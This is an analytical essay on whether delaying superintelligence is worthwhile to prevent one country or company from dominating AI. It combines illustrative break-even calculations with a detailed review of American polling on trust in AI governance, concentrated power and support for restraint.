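Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Jan Kulveit, in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, complains that Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's wishes. People may want their children to have happy lives, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the risks. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means the calculation can't replace asking people what they want.

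Critics also object that Bostrom counts only people alive today, a restriction he states openly. A commenter called habryka argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) had already found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than is rational for humanity.

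Giving more weight to the future can favour taking more risk. Jones finds that at γ = 2, with unlimited consumption and half the death rate, lower discounting raises the acceptable extinction risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. But Jones compares using AI with never using it. A delay of a year or two would do very little harm to people born in 2100, since they would probably have the cures anyway, while permanent dominance could affect their whole lives. Concern for future people is therefore a good reason to accept a short delay if it prevents lock-in.

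### These models price death, not the loss of self-government

In both of Jones's models, the catastrophe is that everyone dies. If one company controlled all advanced AI but kept people alive and prosperous, that would not count as a loss in either model, even if nobody could ever vote the company's managers out. Bostrom mentions concentrated power as a possible side effect of a badly designed pause, but he doesn't include it in his calculations. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter called cousin_it points out this gap and argues that permanent servitude to whoever controls AI could be much worse than death.

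To compare dominance with delay, we need a common unit, such as the number of good years of life a person would give up to avoid living under dominance. Experiments on how people trade off democracy, income and health offer some guidance, but there is no official value for self-government like the one for a statistical life.

### A break-even example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose that dominance would be as bad for a person as losing 8 of 40 remaining good years, and that a delay costs 0.2 years. The delay is worthwhile if

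reduction in the chance of dominance > cost of delay ÷ loss from dominance

The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of dominance by more than 0.2 ÷ 8, or 2.5 percentage points. If it lowers the chance from 20% to 17%, the person gains 0.24 years on average and loses 0.2, so the delay is worthwhile. If it lowers the chance only to 18%, the person gains 0.16 years, which is less than the 0.2 lost.

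A loss of 0.2 years of life per person is plausible for a fairly short delay. With γ = 2 and 20 extra years of life from AI, a one-year delay means losing the equivalent of about 0.13 years through lost growth and 0.15 through lost lifespan, or 0.28 in total. At that rate, a delay of eight or nine months means losing 0.2 years, worth about $50,000 per person at Jones's value of around $250,000 for a year of life. To be worthwhile, the one or two years that Amodei hopes to gain would have to cut the chance of dominance by 3.5 to 7 percentage points.

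The break-even point changes with each input:

| Case | Cost of delay (years) | Loss from dominance (years) | Chance must fall by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.2 | 8 | 2.5 points |
| Delay costs half as much | 0.1 | 8 | 1.25 points |
| Delay costs twice as much | 0.4 | 8 | 5 points |
| Dominance is half as bad | 0.2 | 4 | 5 points |
| Dominance is a minor loss | 0.2 | 1 | 20 points |
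| Dominance is as bad as death | 0.2 | 40 | 0.5 points |
| One-year delay, AI extends life to 1,400 years | 10 | 8 | Never pays |
| As above, but dominance is permanent | 10 | 280 | 3.6 points |

Doubling the loss from delay has the same effect as halving the harm from dominance, so the more uncertain of the two matters more. Longer lives increase the loss from delay, and AI might add 20 years to people's lives or more than 1,000. If dominance is permanent, longer lives also increase the harm from it, because people who live for 1,400 years will spend all of them under it. A loss of 8 years out of 40 is equivalent to 280 out of 1,400, which brings the break-even point back to a few percentage points. Radical life extension therefore makes delay unacceptable only if dominance would be temporary or fairly harmless.

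People can reasonably disagree about how bad dominance would be even if they agree on every forecast, which makes that question harder to settle. Someone who would be content under a generous ruler might demand a 20-point reduction in the risk of dominance before accepting the delay, while someone who would rather die than lose self-government would accept it for half a point.

The most important input is how much the delay changes the chance of dominance, because a delay could raise that chance. In the original example, a delay that lowers the chance by 5 points leaves the person 0.2 years better off. If the delay has no effect on the chance, the person is 0.2 years worse off, and if it raises the chance by 2 points, the person is 0.36 years worse off. Bostrom warns that a pause that exempts national security could move AI into military projects with less democratic oversight and a higher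 risk of a coup. He also warns that the system needed to enforce a global ban might itself become totalitarian.

Some ways of preventing dominance do much better on this test. Antitrust action that barely delayed AI's benefits would be justified even if it reduced the chance of dominance only slightly. Bostrom also finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra safety work, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up. This would also narrow the leader's advantage, but the developer can't give up more than its lead, which Bostrom puts at a few months.

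## Surveys on who should control advanced AI

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on how bad people think life under one dominant actor would be. Pollsters do not appear to have asked this directly in any large survey. They have instead asked whom people trust to run advanced AI, how much they worry about concentrated power and how strongly they want their own country to lead. Nearly all of these surveys are American.

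### Two small experiments on sole control

The closest test of attitudes to single-actor dominance is a pair of randomised experiments that mikko ran on samples of 39 and 40 Americans and described on LessWrong. In the first, participants considered whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI, and most came to the conclusion that no single entity should have it. In the second, they imagined being the US president and chose whether to order a pre-emptive military strike on China after a breakthrough in AI. Neither exercise had a statistically significant effect on support for international cooperation, which was what mikko set out to test.

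This doesn't show that such arguments fail to persuade. If each experiment compared two groups of about 20, it could reliably detect only a very large effect, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. Participants also had little room to move, because they agreed so strongly to begin with:

| Statement or question | Average score, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| No single country should have sole control over superintelligent AI | Above 6 |
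| Almost no one can be trusted with sole, permanent control | About 6 |
| A joint international project would be preferable to a competitive race | 5.6 to 6.1 |
| Trust in any single entity to control superintelligent AI | About 2 |

If answers to the first statement typically varied by about a point, nearly everyone in the treated group would have had to choose 7 for the experiment to reliably detect a change.

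Liberals and conservatives gave similar scores. The LessWrong commenter who expected people to reject sole control of anything was a little more surprised by the support for a joint project. The commenter warned that this support depends on the wording, because "competitive race" is an unattractive description of the alternative and "keeping America ahead" might have drawn more support.

No figure supports mikko's claim that people would accept slower national progress. Respondents' preference for a joint project doesn't show that they would, because they may have expected it to be just as fast.

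Among conservatives, 90% ordered the military strike, compared with 20% of liberals, even though the two groups held similar views on cooperation. The percentages may come from only about ten people in each group, but they suggest that people who agree that nobody should have sole control can disagree sharply about what to do when a rival is about to get it.

### Whom Americans would trust to run advanced AI

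RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed a much larger and nationally representative sample of 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) covers the questions on national rivalry. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, add those on oversight. Respondents gave three ratings out of 10:

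| Question | Rated it 6 or higher | Rated it 10 |
|---|---|---|
| How important is it to monitor and oversee the most capable AI? | 78% | 48% |
| How important is it that the United States be the world leader in AI? | 72% | 37% |
| How concerned would you be if China were the world leader? | 72% | 38% |

The monitoring question was easy to agree with because it proposed oversight by "a responsible entity" and mentioned no drawbacks. Wanting American leadership and fearing Chinese leadership are also less closely related than the table suggests. Their correlation was 0.56, so one rating accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the desire for American leadership is largely about AI's opportunities, and that the fear of Chinese leadership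 is about China in general.

The survey then asked whom respondents would trust most "to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "None of the above". Among those who chose a substantive option, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues find this striking because so many of the same people wanted the United States to lead.

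However, "None of the above" was the most common single answer, so support for partnerships was weaker than "more than half" suggests. For example, if a third of respondents had chosen "None of the above", half of the rest would be only a third of the full sample.

A public-private partnership between the US government and one AI developer could dominate AI as thoroughly as either could alone, and perhaps more so, since the government would have less reason to restrain its partner. Only the multinational option clearly spreads control among countries, though it could still give one member the final say.

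Sargent and colleagues also estimated how each attitude affects the choice, holding the other attitudes, age, income and sex constant. Converting their coefficients into odds shows how much one extra point on each rating changes the odds of choosing an option over "None of the above":

| One extra point on | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | Private firms | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
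| Importance of monitoring | +23% | No clear effect | −9% | +12% |
| Importance of US leadership | +18% | +28% | +19% | +26% |
| Concern about China leading | No clear effect | No clear effect | +11% | +14% |

Concern about China makes people more likely to favour American institutions. Someone who rates their concern at 10 has nearly four times the odds of choosing the US government over "None of the above" as someone who rates it at 0, and nearly three times the odds of choosing private firms. Wanting the United States to lead, by contrast, raises support for multinational control as well. Fear of a rival therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle to shared control than national ambition is.

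### What "None of the above" might mean

Sargent and colleagues treat "None of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. They may be partly right, because the question offered no "don't know" option and people without a view had to choose another answer. Women chose "None of the above" over partnerships or private firms more often than men did, and the poorest households chose it over partnerships more often than households with incomes above $50,000 did. Women were also more often unsure in a different survey, the Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), in which 37% of women and 29% of men were not sure whether China or the United States was ahead.

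But taken literally, the answer means that the respondent trusts none of the institutions listed, and other surveys show that this view is common. Axios reported that nearly half of respondents in the July 2026 YouGov poll for the Little Tech Association did not trust any of the institutions offered to manage AI. The choices were small businesses, large tech companies, state and local officials, Congress and the Trump administration.

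In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, described in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), one in five respondents trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. This answer can reflect either ignorance or distrust. It was more common among people who had never used AI (35%) or said they knew nothing about it (31%), which suggests that some of those who gave it had no opinion. But it was also more common among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects (30%) and those who scored highest on a test of what AI can do (26%), and people in these two groups probably did have opinions.

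Some respondents may also have wanted a manager who wasn't on RAND's list. The monitoring question had mentioned a non-profit as a possible overseer, but the list of possible managers left out non-profits, universities and independent scientists, which Americans tend to trust most with AI. "None of the above" probably combines people who wanted a different manager, people without an opinion and people who distrust every institution on the list, and the survey can't separate them. People without an opinion might come to support whichever institution a government proposed, while people who distrust every institution on the list would probably oppose it.

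Opinions look firmer when a survey gives people fewer ways to avoid choosing. In December 2025, a Fox News poll found voters divided over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About a tenth wanted no regulation, so almost everyone gave a definite answer, though many may hold their view only weakly.

### Trust depends on the job

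Two large surveys a few months apart show how much the results depend on the question asked. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports whom Americans trust to govern AI. Fathom is an AI governance non-profit that takes no corporate donations and advocates a bigger role for independent experts. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans through YouGov in late 2025 and asked whom they trusted to decide how AI is developed and used.

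| Institution | Fathom, early 2026 | Anthropic, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 71% | 43% |
| Tech or AI companies | 61% | 15% |
| Federal agencies or government | 51% | 20% |
| State and local government | | 19% |
| International bodies | | 20% |
| Elected officials | 37% | |

Trust in companies can't really have quadrupled over one winter. People may be willing to let a company set safety limits on its own product but not to let it decide how everyone will use AI. Different answer scales could also explain some of the gap. The second question is closer to the issue of dominance. Anthropic also has no commercial reason to exaggerate distrust of AI companies.

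Independent experts come first in both surveys, but they don't build AI or own the computers that run it. They can inspect a developer only if someone gives them access, and they can stop it only if someone acts on what they find. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, found a similar preference in a Gallup survey, where 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company. The public has a fairly clear idea of who should check AI but is much less sure who should control it.

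International bodies get more support when people are asked who should be responsible for AI. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 US registered voters and 120 AI experts on who should manage risks from advanced AI. More than half of each group chose treaties, intergovernmental organisations or non-governmental ones, while about 26% of voters chose tech companies. International scientific organisations were also the top choice in the Bryson Gillette survey for who should determine how to develop advanced AI. But in Anthropic's survey, only 20% trusted international bodies to decide. These findings are compatible, because Americans could think that a global technology needs a global manager without trusting any existing international body.

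GovAI (2019) found that Americans trusted the US military and universities most to build AI, and trusted tech companies more than the government to manage it. At the time, voters also worried more about big government than Big Tech, by 58% to 35%. By 2026, more voters were worried about Big Tech than big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. But a CBS News poll, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, found doubts about government policy in every age group, so trust in the government has not replaced trust in companies. Many people distrust both, which is a problem for the idea that a government could take over a dominant company.

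### Worry about concentrated power

Americans worry about concentrated power when pollsters mention it, though they worry about many other things too. In the Bryson Gillette survey, which questioned 2,000 adults in autumn 2025, respondents first read about "Expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled people across many tasks. They then read about "Superhuman AI", meaning systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". For each, they rated possible benefits as reasons to develop it and possible risks as reasons not to:

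| Reason | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Against: concentration of power | 63% | 65% |
| Against: range across all six risks | 59% to 64% | 61% to 66% |
| For: competing with other countries | 60% | 59% |

For expert-level AI, the risk was a "massive concentration of wealth and power". For superhuman AI, it was power for "whoever creates technology".

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) lists concentration of power among the top reasons not to develop advanced AI. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so it has an interest in the result. The ranking is nearly meaningless because all six risks in the survey scored within five points of each other, with a margin of error of ±2.2 points. Respondents may have been expressing general unease or just agreeing with each item.

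If 65% of respondents saw concentrated power as a good reason not to build superhuman AI and 59% saw international competition as a good reason to build it, at least 24% must have believed both. People who knew more about AI's current abilities were more likely to hold each view. Among the best informed, 75% cited concentrated power and 65% cited competition, so at least 40% held both views. The two views can be consistent, because someone could fear a developer having this power but fear a foreign government having it even more.

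The same survey gives some idea of what people would miss if AI slowed down. For expert-level AI, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop it and 70% said the same of faster growth. That fits the economic argument that people should find growth easier to give up than health. But only 58% thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI, fewer than the 66% who cited abundance and an end to scarcity. Many people find ordinary cures more appealing than the radical life extension that makes delay so harmful in Bostrom's calculations.

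Other surveys make it easier to tell concern about power from general worry about AI. The Future of Life Institute cites a March 2025 YouGov survey in which 74% of respondents were concerned that AI could concentrate power in technology companies, while 37% were concerned that it could end the human race.

In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes a survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes tools for better reasoning. In October 2025, it asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI. One was concentrated power, defined as the risk that a few people, companies or governments could gain "disproportionate control over society by monopolizing advanced AI systems", which is close to dominance by one country or company. This ranked fifth, behind misinformation, scams, authoritarian control and job losses, while superintelligence ranked 13th.

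These ranks are approximate because the scores in the middle of the list were close. But respondents were reliably more concerned about authoritarian control than about most other problems, including concentrated power. People may find it easier to picture a state using cameras to watch its citizens than a company employing a billion digital workers. Concentration of power is dangerous mainly because of what it allows someone to do, so people may express more concern about dominance when asked about a specific abuse than when asked about dominance itself.

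Clearer Thinking also randomly gave about half its participants a longer description of each problem, with examples. This raised average concern by only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant. The result suggests that pollsters don't greatly inflate concern by describing AI's dangers in detail, and that campaigners won't increase it much by explaining them. It is better evidence about campaigning than mikko's experiments, because it comes from ten times as many people.

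People express the strongest feelings in surveys about companies, though the sponsors of these surveys often have something to gain. In the Little Tech Association poll, 71% of respondents thought Big Tech companies had too much power, and 2% thought they had too little. The association's founding members include the start-up investor Y Combinator and the software companies Proton and Replit, and it has urged the US government not to ban Chinese open-source models. But a biased question is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, and Anthropic, which has the opposite incentive, found similar distrust in its own survey.

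The poll also found 67% in favour of stronger antitrust laws and 4% against, which leaves more than a quarter without a clear position. Respondents can favour such laws because of prices, privacy or small businesses, so the figure doesn't measure fear that one company will dominate AI. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) later reported that more than half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. This result is also ambiguous, because some of them may object to companies and others to superintelligence whoever builds it.

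### Wanting to lead and wanting to dominate

RAND concludes that Americans agree with the White House that AI is a race the country must win. But RAND asked only about being "the world leader", while the Trump administration's stated aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance. The survey shows that Americans want to be first, but not whether they want to be so dominant that nobody else can check them.

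In the Pew Research Center's survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, 43% thought American leadership was extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. The 43% is lower than RAND's 72%, probably because the surveys used different cut-off points and not because opinion changed. In RAND's survey about 45% chose 9 or 10, close to the share in Pew's top two categories, and including Pew's "somewhat important" raises its total to 77%.

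Pew found that 36% of Americans believed China was more advanced in AI and only 12% believed the United States was, although American models lead the main rankings. People who think China is ahead may want the United States to lead because they want to avoid being dominated. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead (43% to 30%) and less likely to think American leadership was important.

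Gallup's survey shows most clearly that most Americans want their country to lead in AI but few want it to work alone. Vigers and Lall report that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But when Gallup asked how the country should develop it, 42% preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% preferred a smaller group of close allies, and 14% preferred working independently. Gallup's partner in the survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American competitiveness in technology, so a public preference for cooperation doesn't obviously serve its interests.

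A coalition led by the United States might still dominate everyone outside it. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that Americans' support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when the question said that the United States would have to cede control.

Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Yet most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China does, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Americans could therefore reject a policy that gives up on competing with China, even if they care more about safety.

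Americans thus oppose dominance by China or by a company much more clearly than dominance by their own country. They reject sole control by anyone when asked in general terms, but the only good evidence for this comes from 79 people answering a question that is hard to answer any other way. A better survey would randomly assign respondents to otherwise identical questions about the United States, China or a single company. If people objected to all three about equally, they would be objecting on principle. If most of them accepted American dominance, policies restraining companies would have much firmer support than policies restraining the United States.

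### Party, age and country

Republicans care more than Democrats about American leadership. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important. Gallup found that 58% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans wanted a broad coalition. But only 19% of Republicans wanted the United States to work alone, so the parties differ more about how many allies to have than about whether to have any. Fathom found that Republicans were the only group to prefer full national control of AI to international coordination.

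Travis M. found no meaningful link between political views and concern about concentrated power, though conservatives were somewhat less concerned about inequality caused by AI. They may be more open to an argument about freedom from a powerful company or state than to one about who gets rich. Conservatives differ over which to fear more, and Fox News found that very conservative voters still considered big government a greater threat than Big Tech.

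Age makes the biggest difference to views on American leadership:

| Age | Leadership extremely or very important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 29 | 26% | 36% |
| 30 to 49 | 37% | 25% |
| 50 to 64 | 51% | 16% |
| 65 and older | 56% | 11% |

Pew's figures for young Americans may partly reflect dislike of AI rather than objection to national dominance. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, and someone who thinks that has little reason to want their country to be best at it. Young people were also no keener on sharing control in RAND's survey, where members of Generation X and older people had about 1.7 times Generation Z's odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "None of the above".

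There is little evidence from other countries, and most of it concerns trust in products. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that distrust of AI brands is almost entirely limited to rich English-speaking countries. In Africa, South America and Asia, trust in ChatGPT and Gemini exceeds distrust by about 50 points on average. People there may worry less about American AI companies, or they may like a useful chatbot without having thought about who controls it.

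American surveys are no guide to how people in other countries view rivals. People elsewhere who fear dominance by a foreign country could be thinking of the United States as easily as China, and Pew has found that people in many countries now view China more positively than the United States.

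## Polls that make people choose between AI progress and restraint

When American pollsters make people choose between faster AI progress and some form of restraint, they nearly always find a majority for restraint. In the 2025 Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, 9% preferred speed with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure.

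The relevance of these polls to dominance depends on what people thought they would lose and gain. Several pollsters describe the loss as slower progress. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) covers an Axios Harris poll on whether companies should develop AI slowly or quickly. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports on a poll in which voters chose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that favours cautious development, gives the full wording of a survey in which voters read objections to regulation, such as red tape.

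Other pollsters describe restraint as losing ground to other countries. Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, report a Public First question in which restraint meant letting China or another country lead. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a similar question by Change Research. TIME covered an earlier AI Policy Institute poll about racing China, and Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes another question that mentioned China. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which the alternative to safe development was staying ahead of the world.

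Only one of these pollsters asked about preventing monopolies. The Future of Life Institute published the results as *AI Principles* (2026) in March 2026, alongside the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement of principles it supports.

| Poll | Sample | What people might lose through restraint | What they get in return | Restraint | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, May 2024 | US adults | The lead, by "letting other countries like China take the lead" | Responsible development | 35% | 43% |
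| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | A "decisive advantage" over China | No country builds powerful AI | 50% | 23% |
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Time, by "developing AI capabilities more slowly" | Rules for safety and data security | 80% | 9% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Americans | Time, if caution "delays breakthroughs" | Fewer mistakes | 77% | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | A chance to "stay ahead of countries like China" | Management of risks | About 80% | About 20% |
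| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | "faster progress and better tools" | No monopolies, shared benefits, public influence | 69% | 16% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | The lead, by potentially "ceding the lead in AI to China" | Stricter rules | Majority | Minority |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Some priority for "promoting innovation" | Protection of the public interest | 80% | 19% |
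| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Speed, if rules "create red tape and slow American innovation" | Safety review like that for new drugs | 68% | 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | A chance to "stay ahead of the rest of the world" | Safe and responsible development | 73% | 23% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because almost everyone chose a side in some polls while many people were undecided in others. Among people who chose a side, 90% chose restraint in the Gallup survey, 81% in the Future of Life Institute's, 76% in Reuters/Ipsos's and 45% in Public First's.

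Two of the organisations in the table campaign for caution and might have worded their questions to get it. But their results are similar to those of Fox News, which has a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly interview voters, mostly by telephone. A biased sponsor therefore can't explain why all the polls except Public First's agree.

### Safety is the usual reward

In eight of the ten questions, choosing restraint means choosing AI that is safer, more reliable or better regulated, rather than AI that more people control.

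The Future of Life Institute asked a question much closer to the issue, giving respondents a choice between two statements. The first was that AI must not create monopolies or concentrate control, that everyone should share its benefits, and that the public should guide big decisions about it. The second was that the best AI will be concentrated anyway, because building it takes so much computing power, money and talent, and that since this concentration "can drive faster progress", the government should not punish size with heavy antitrust action or make companies share. Respondents preferred the first statement by 69% to 16%, with 15% unsure.

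This is good evidence that Americans dislike AI monopolies even after reading a case for them, but weaker evidence that they would give anything up to prevent them. Respondents were told only that concentration *can* bring better tools, and they could easily have doubted that it would. The winning statement also combines three ideas, so someone who mainly wants a share of the profits would choose it as readily as someone who fears for self-government.

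The same people rated a simpler principle, that society must avoid AI monopolies that concentrate power, stifle innovation and endanger entrepreneurs. Again 69% agreed, but only 7% disagreed and 24% were unsure. The argument for concentration therefore doesn't seem to have reduced the majority, though more than twice as many people disagreed when the question included it. But the simpler principle describes monopolies as bad for innovation, so many who agreed may have believed that breaking them up would speed AI's benefits. If so, they were not accepting a trade-off.

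People also felt less strongly about monopolies than about losing control of AI. About half (49%) strongly agreed with the principle on monopolies, while 69% strongly agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful AI down promptly. Of the survey's six pairs of statements, the one on monopolies produced the smallest majority for restraint, though three others were within four points.

The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), which summarises the survey, gives more prominence to a question in which one statement won by 80% to 10%, with support from 73% of Trump voters. But that statement covered human control, privacy, children's safety and legal liability as well as concentrated power, so the result can't show how much concentrated power mattered. The 69% result is a better measure of support for dispersing power.

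The AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll comes closest to testing views on dominance by a country. According to TIME, half of respondents wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and demanding tests. Only 23% wanted to build it as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. Most Americans were evidently not demanding dominance for their own country. But respondents who chose prevention were not necessarily against American dominance either, because a country that could stop everyone else from building powerful AI would have extraordinary power.

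None of the ten questions was about accepting a delayed medical treatment or a lower income to prevent one country or company from dominating AI. In the Future of Life Institute's question, the benefit of restraint is dispersed power, but the sacrifice is only a vague loss of progress. In Axios Harris's, the sacrifice is delayed breakthroughs, which could include medical ones, but the benefit is fewer mistakes. Pollsters do not appear to have asked the public about the whole trade-off, so the large majorities for restraint do not show whether people would accept it.

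### "Slower innovation" hardly changes the answer

The institute's June 2026 survey allows a rough test of whether mentioning a loss matters. Three of its questions were about formal safety reviews before companies release their most advanced models:

- When respondents chose between required and voluntary review and read nothing about the drawbacks, 65% wanted required review and 22% voluntary.
- When they first read that too much regulation could create red tape and slow American innovation, 68% wanted a formal review and 20% a lighter approach.
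- When they read arguments from both supporters and opponents, 65% supported a formal review and 19% opposed it.

So warning people about slower innovation made no visible difference to support. The questions' wording also differed in other ways, and the second question may have made review more attractive by comparing it to drug approval. But if many people had been worried about slower innovation, support should have fallen in at least one of the two later questions.

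This is probably because "slower innovation" doesn't specify what people would give up. It could mean a later cancer drug or a later chatbot update. The AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), lists faster drug discovery among the gains that opponents of regulation fear losing, but none of the survey's questions mentioned that loss.

The institute emphasises that support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking about it. But the policies changed along with the wording, so the range may only show that people like some policies more than others. In one question, 78% preferred safety standards to having no AI regulation, while in another, 59% supported tests by government experts for national security risks.

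The same problem affects a comparison of the objections that the institute attached to each policy, but one result is still interesting:

| Proposal | Main objections that respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
| Formal safety review | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65% | 19% |
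| Export controls on AI | Less competitive US companies, more AI development abroad | 64% | 16% |
| Government tests for national security risks | Slower American development, too much government influence | 59% | 23% |
| Shared international safety standards | Foreign influence, slower progress while China continues | 55% | 26% |

Shared international standards did worst, and they were the only proposal whose critics warned that China would carry on without restrictions. Republicans supported them by only 49% to 33%. The warning about foreign influence may have mattered just as much as the one about China.

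The word "allies" also seems to make cooperation more popular. Few people in Gallup's survey wanted the United States to develop AI without allies. When Fox News asked in May 2026 whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently, voters split 51% to 49%. About six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, and about six in ten Republicans wanted independence. The questions also differed in topic, since Gallup asked about developing AI and Fox News about regulating it. Still, "other countries" include China, which an agreement to stop any single country from dominating AI would probably have to include.

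### When China might take the lead

Public First's question was the only one in the main table where speed was the most popular answer. Respondents chose between developing AI rapidly, so that the United States stayed at the frontier with the world's most powerful systems, and developing it responsibly, even if this meant slowing down and letting a country like China lead. Speed led by 43% to 35%, and the remaining 22% didn't know.

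Many other pollsters have mentioned China and found large majorities for caution. Their results probably differ from Public First's because of where they mentioned it. The December 2025 Fox News poll gave staying ahead of China as a reason to go fast, but its careful option did not say that America would fall behind, so respondents could choose it and still hope to keep the lead. Public First made losing the lead part of the careful option.

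The AI Policy Institute's poll, conducted about a month after Public First's, supports this explanation. TIME reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. The institute therefore presented caution as a defence against America's enemies, whereas Public First had presented it as a concession to China. Opinion is very unlikely to have changed enough in a month to explain the different results.

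Change Research's results are harder to explain this way. In April 2026, most voters preferred stricter rules even if this might mean ceding the lead to China, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Americans may have become more cautious after 2024, but any large change must have happened by early 2025, because Swartz reports similar results from a survey of 2,299 voters that March. In that survey, the drawback was that American companies would be less competitive. The wording could also explain the results, since "stricter rules" may sound like a smaller sacrifice than "slowing down", and a possible loss of the lead is less bad than a certain one.

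The poll by America's New Majority Project, a campaign group, is consistent with both results. More Americans saw Chinese leadership in AI as the greater risk to their safety than rapid American development. The group concluded that the Chinese threat can weaken support for restrictions, but rapid development remained a minority choice.

The people in Public First's 43% may still be willing to make sacrifices to prevent dominance. Dupont and colleagues published 16 of the reasons that supporters of the frontier gave, and nearly all concern national strength or rivals. One man did not want China "ahead in anything", and only one person mentioned saving lives. These respondents wanted speed because they feared what another country would do with better AI, and they may have been accepting greater risks from AI to stop that country.

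Supporters of responsible development gave a wider range of reasons, including ethics, the quality of the finished product and fear of robots taking over. One Republican man thought the United States could deal with China more easily than with out-of-control AI. Both sides saw danger in AI but disagreed about whether it came mainly from the technology or from whoever had it first.

In its 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute also asked Americans whether it mattered more to keep powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintain the country's strategic advantage, or to give developers the freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. Respondents chose national advantage by 71% to 17%, and support was slightly higher among Democrats (77%) than Republicans (74%).

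This is the clearest case of people ranking control over AI above its benefits, but they wanted their own country to have that control. RAND and Pew Research Center also found wide support for American leadership. Someone who would give up benefits to keep AI from China might not give up any to let Europeans or Indians limit American power.

### A milder option changes a great deal

The largest effect of wording in the June 2026 survey came from changing the alternative. Two questions included almost exactly the same temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, which would last until research proved that such systems were safe. Only the other option changed:

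| Choice | For the first option | For the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban or regulatory guardrails | 21% | 66% |

When people could choose safety measures instead of the ban, most did, and support for the ban fell by 42 points. The measures had to address extreme risks, including biological weapons and loss of human control, so they were meant to provide most of the ban's protection without stopping progress.

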